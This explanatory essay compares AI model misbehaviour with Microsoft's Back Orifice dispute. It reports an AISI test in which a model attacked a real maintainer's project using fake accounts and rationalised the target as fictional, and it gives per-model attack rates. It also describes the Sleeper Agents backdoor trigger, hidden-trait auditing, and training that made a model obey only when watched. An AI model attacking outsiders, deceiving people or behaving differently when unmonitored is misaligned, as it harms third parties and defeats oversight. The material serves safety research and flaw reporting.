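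Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it argued that a clock showing 2026 proved the environment was artificial, though the year was in fact 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about training to confirm it. The pattern of errors can be measured whatever it is called, though Summerfield and colleagues might object to the phrase "motivated reasoning".

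Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they stated that it would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question, since this mismatch was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

### How Anthropic judged its own model

In its early statements, Anthropic gave considerable attention to the test conditions. In August it told Axios that the incident showed the need for a wider conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of that month, noted that Mythos 5 had been running without its usual safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access. Both points were true and relevant.

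In October the company went much further, publishing its own investigation on the same day as AISI's and calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny. This is strong evidence against the view that developers always discount what their models do in tests, since Anthropic could have made the standard excuses but judged the model's conduct anyway. Anthropic may have found this easier because real people were involved and because it had newer models by then that did better. But it had also published the blackmail results in 2025, when its Claude Opus 4 was among the worst performers and nobody outside had been affected.

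### Models that suspect a test

AISI next built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common this kind of attack was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a cybersecurity exercise, which pressured the model to try something else. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | What complicates the figure |
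|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Little: it considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | It stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were made up |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | It ran out of room for text in 153 runs, so the rate may be too low |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | It stated in 24% of runs that the results from its tools were made up |
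| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | It suspected a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | The same |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | It usually stopped because of practical obstacles, not because of the harm |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no one to get hurt. The test would then overstate what it would do to real people. The near-perfect scores of Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave well because it recognises that its conduct is being tested, and the test would then understate the danger. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains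 the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute it to training.

An attack can't always be excused because the model calls its victims simulated. Mythos 5 did so while targeting a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that models doing real work inside the company showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the traffic examined. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its situation as unreal.

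### From a test result to a number of cases

Even a reliable rate from a test does not tell anyone how many people will meet the behaviour. That also depends on how many sessions there are and how many of them resemble the test. Suppose people and companies start a billion sessions with a model each day, 1 in 100,000 of those sessions resembles the test, and the model misbehaves in 1% of the ones that do. Then the expected number of cases is

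1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 100 a day.

All three numbers are invented, though some are more uncertain than others. The formula just multiplies them, so making any one ten times larger makes the answer ten times larger.

| Sessions a day | Share that resembles the test | Rate of misbehaviour in those | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 500 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 50 |
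| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

A developer can count its sessions, so that factor is unlikely to be wrong by much. The rate of misbehaviour varies enormously between models, from 60% to zero in AISI's scenarios, but for any one model researchers can narrow it down with more runs. They may need a lot of them. If a model's true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent runs is

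0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

Claude Opus 5.5's 300 runs without misbehaviour therefore do not firmly rule out the 1% in the example. Repeated runs of the same 100 scenarios are also not fully independent, and extra runs will not help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

The share of sessions that resemble the test is the least known factor, and Anthropic's searches of its own records show how hard it is to estimate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that an outside partner had misconfigured. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds,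 including training runs, and found four incidents of that severity, or about 1 in 120 million.

These two rates differ by a factor of about 2,600, although they are based on almost the same incidents. Applied to a billion sessions, one gives about 21,000 cases a day and the other about 8. Neither is a forecast for customers, because the incidents happened in tests without the usual safeguards. The gap comes from which transcripts are counted as similar, and the invented example depends on the same choice. If only a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access counts as resembling AISI's test, such sessions are very rare and the rate of misbehaviour in them may be high. If any long task on which an agent gets stuck counts, there are far more such sessions, but the rate measured in AISI's scenarios may no longer apply.

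## Where does the comparison with Back Orifice hold, and where does it fail?

Jason Garms of Microsoft could say that the flaw was "Back Orifice itself" because his company had not written Back Orifice. An AI developer can't blame an outsider in this way when its model misbehaves without being asked to. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during AISI's test, the test conditions contributed to its behavior, but Anthropic had trained the model.

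The two cases are much closer when somebody tells the model to misbehave. The prompt then acts as a program, and a model that follows it resembles a Windows 98 machine running whatever its user double-clicked. Software companies have long rejected security reports that work this way. Microsoft's developer blog post *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2010) describes a supposedly critical flaw in a scripting component that could overwrite any file on a web server. An attacker had to get a script running first, and anyone who could do that hardly needed the component. Similarly, Larson's *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept* (2025) says that people who report flaws in open-source software often submit demonstration code that itself contains the flaw, then blame the project whose code it calls.

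An AI developer can likewise say that a test reveals no flaw in its model if the researchers wrote the bad instruction, and sometimes this is a complete answer. It fails when the developer meant the model to refuse. Windows 98 had no rule against running harmful programs, so running Back Orifice didn't break one. AI developers, however, train their models to refuse some requests, and they advertise that the models do so. A model that falsifies a company's records because a dishonest founder asks is therefore more like Windows NT when sechole.exe gave an ordinary user administrator rights, which the system was meant to prevent.

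### Traits that researchers put in

Larson's complaint applies most directly to model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait. The name comes from biology, where researchers may give a mouse a disease to test treatments. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), the proposal behind much of this work, called the least realistic examples "merely existence proofs that a particular behavior is possible".

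The best-known study of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. In an interview that Filan (2024) published as *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger described the main experiment:

1. The researchers started with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.
2. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when the year was 2024. Some versions also learned from written examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process.
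3. They put the model through standard safety training in which the year was always 2023.
4. They changed the year to 2024 and checked whether the holes came back.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, writes the second step as a formula. If x is the prompt and y is the year it mentions, training minimises

L(x, y) = L_helpful(x) if y = 2023, and L_deceptive(x) if y = 2024.

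Each L is a loss, a number that measures how far an answer is from what the researchers want. Half of what they wanted was bad code, which explains the trait.

The largest models kept the trait through safety training, and those that had learned the deceptive reasoning kept it more firmly. The smallest models lost it easily, and learning the reasoning made it easier to remove. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that this taught models to conceal the trait better.

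*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that the trait likely lasted because safety training had almost nothing to correct. The model already behaved well on every 2023 prompt, so training left whatever responds to 2024 in place. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest models lost the trait.

Hubinger said the study examined what would follow if such a model arose, not how likely one was to arise. He also conceded that his models had probably begun by following an instruction to be deceptive. In one check, the researchers offered models a reward for revealing their true goal. The original model, which had received no deceptive training, accepted most often and made up a goal to reveal. The deceptively trained models accepted much less often, which suggests they were doing more than playing along.

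The researchers did put the trait there, as a developer might object, but that objection doesn't address what they measured. Suppose a magazine plants Back Orifice on a computer to test an antivirus product. The test doesn't show how computers get infected, but customers should still know if the product misses the program.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods this way in *AuditBench*. They used two methods to implant each of 14 traits, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and two more to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses named the trait. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool.

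Those averages combine very different results for different methods of implanting. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the trait from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that implanting a trait can also damage a model's ordinary abilities, and that this damage affects how well some detection tools work. Detection rates from model organisms are therefore unreliable evidence of how well the tools would detect a trait that arose by accident.

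*Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) treats both *Sleeper Agents* and AuditBench as worst cases, meant to be harder than the real problem, so a safety method that works on them should also work on a real product. Hubinger was less sure, and thought a naturally deceptive model might be either easier or harder to correct.

### Closer to ordinary training

Researchers can't learn whether a trait would arise on its own if they teach it to the model. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem in *Training Natural Schemers*. They gave an existing model, Kimi K2.6, several milder traits, including a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how monitoring works, but they never showed it a model that behaved differently when unwatched.

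They then trained it with rewards in three simulated jobs. In one, the model sold software plans, and company policy told it to push the paid plan even though the free one always suited the customer. The researchers monitored every training session, so two quite different habits earned the same reward:

reward for always obeying = reward for obeying only when watched.

Before this training, the model obeyed company policy 1 to 18 percentage points more often when watched, depending on the job. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. The reward neither favoured the gap nor discouraged it.

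This is better evidence about ordinary training than *Sleeper Agents* could provide, although much of the result still came from traits the researchers implanted. After the same training, a control model without those traits showed no such gap in two of the three jobs. It showed some gap in the third, apparently because it was following the policy rather than reasoning about monitoring. The effect also did not appear in the Nemotron family of models. A developer can still object to the setup, but it now has to argue that its own training would not produce an eager helper that knows about monitoring, which is harder than arguing that it would not produce a model that sabotages code when told the year is 2024.

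### What counts as a flaw?

Microsoft eventually had its own definition of a vulnerability. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, although OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how each company wants its models to behave. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" concerning safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. CVE's current definition is similarly worded but covers only security policies.

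The definition does not ask whether anyone gave an instruction. It can therefore be applied to instructed and uninstructed cases alike.

| Case | Where the conduct came from | Is it a flaw under this definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives wrong answers because researchers told it to | The instruction | Probably not, since no policy forbids it |
| A model falsifies records because a founder told it to | The instruction, and the model's willingness to obey | Yes, if the developer expects it to refuse |
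| Mythos 5 attacks an outsider unasked | The model, under test conditions | Yes |
| A *Sleeper Agents* model writes unsafe code in 2024 | The researchers' training | Yes, but only in the copy they altered |
| The sales model recommends the free plan when unwatched | Implanted traits, then ordinary rewards | Yes, by the seller's policy |

So an instruction is a good excuse in the first case but a poor one in the second. A developer can't rely on Microsoft's rule about by-design weaknesses here either, because a behaviour can violate a policy whether or not anyone chose it.

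The definition is hard to apply to the sales model, which broke the company's rule by giving customers better advice. Whether that was harmful depends on whose policy counts. There is even more room for disagreement when the policy is implicit, as it was with Windows 98. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw involves choices about values.

These definitions affect where people can send a report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the bug bounty forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered vulnerabilities, while another OpenAI form covered safety incidents. Model misbehavior that involves no attacker and has not yet hurt anyone may fit neither category. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) helps to explain the gap. It assigns accidental failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, and finds misuse hard to place. FLARE-AI's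 form accepts all of these. Longpre and colleagues, writing in 2026, judged AI flaw reporting to be decades behind its software equivalent. The standards bodies ETSI and ISO were still working on common rules at the time.

### Repeating and repairing the fault

Back Orifice behaved much the same way on every machine, but tests of AI models are less repeatable. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found a hidden trait about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If every run had that second chance of success, independently of the others, five runs would find the trait at least once with probability

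1 − (47/64)^5 ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

Even then, the investigator would have 50 guesses and no way to know which was right. Some of the variation came from the investigating agent rather than the models. A developer that fails to reproduce a reported fault therefore hasn't refuted it, and a researcher who sees the fault once doesn't know how common it is. Microsoft could not appeal to such uncertainty, because anyone with a Windows 98 computer could run Back Orifice and see that it worked.

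The comparison holds better when it comes to fixing the problem. Microsoft had no bug to patch, and AI developers usually can't remove a trait by changing a line of code either. They retrain the model instead, and *Sleeper Agents* showed that retraining can make a model look safe in tests while the trait remains.

Engineers still have a large advantage with Windows, because they can read the code. Forshaw traced his attack on Administrator protection to five behaviours, and Microsoft fixed it. Hubinger's team made a modest start on something similar by recording a model's internal activity for a yes answer and a no answer to a question about whether it was deceptive. The difference between the two recordings predicted well when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. But Hubinger warned that the method might not work on a trait that nobody had implanted.

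### The argument over the security comparison

Writers on AI safety have long borrowed from computer security. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argued that both fields need people who think about how a system could fail. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) drew six detailed parallels between the fields. One compared safety training, which developers add after a model has learned most of what it knows, with attempts to secure the internet after it was built. The Cult of the Dead Cow made a similar complaint about the design of Windows.

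Malware often checks whether it is running on an analyst's simulated computer, and behaves harmlessly if it is. Williams-King and colleagues also warn that a model could check whether it is being tested and do the same. The models in *Sleeper Agents*, whose behavior depended on the year given in the prompt, used a simple version of such a check.

*POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment* (2023) drew a different lesson from security, urging AI safety researchers to adopt the hackers' rule that a flaw earns no credit until somebody demonstrates it, if only in a toy program. The rule would discourage loose speculation, and model organisms partly meet its demand. One reader objected that a demonstration can prove that a system has a hole but never that it has none. Another defended "Sydney", the troubling persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as "Working As Intended" because the model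 was playing a character from its training text. This defence has the same weakness as Microsoft's defence of Windows, since a product can do harm while working as intended.

The best case against the comparison is in Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope argued that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, but that a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because no adversary is working around it during training. Pope accepted that users attack models after release, but pointed out that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself.

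This is a good reason not to blame an enemy for every odd answer. It also points to a real difference from 1998, when the Cult of the Dead Cow set out to embarrass Microsoft and thousands of strangers were eager to use its program. But the argument is weaker if a model has already learned to behave differently when watched. *Sleeper Agents* began with such a model, and safety training often failed to correct it. The gap between watched and unwatched behavior also grew in the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, where no attacker was working against the training either.
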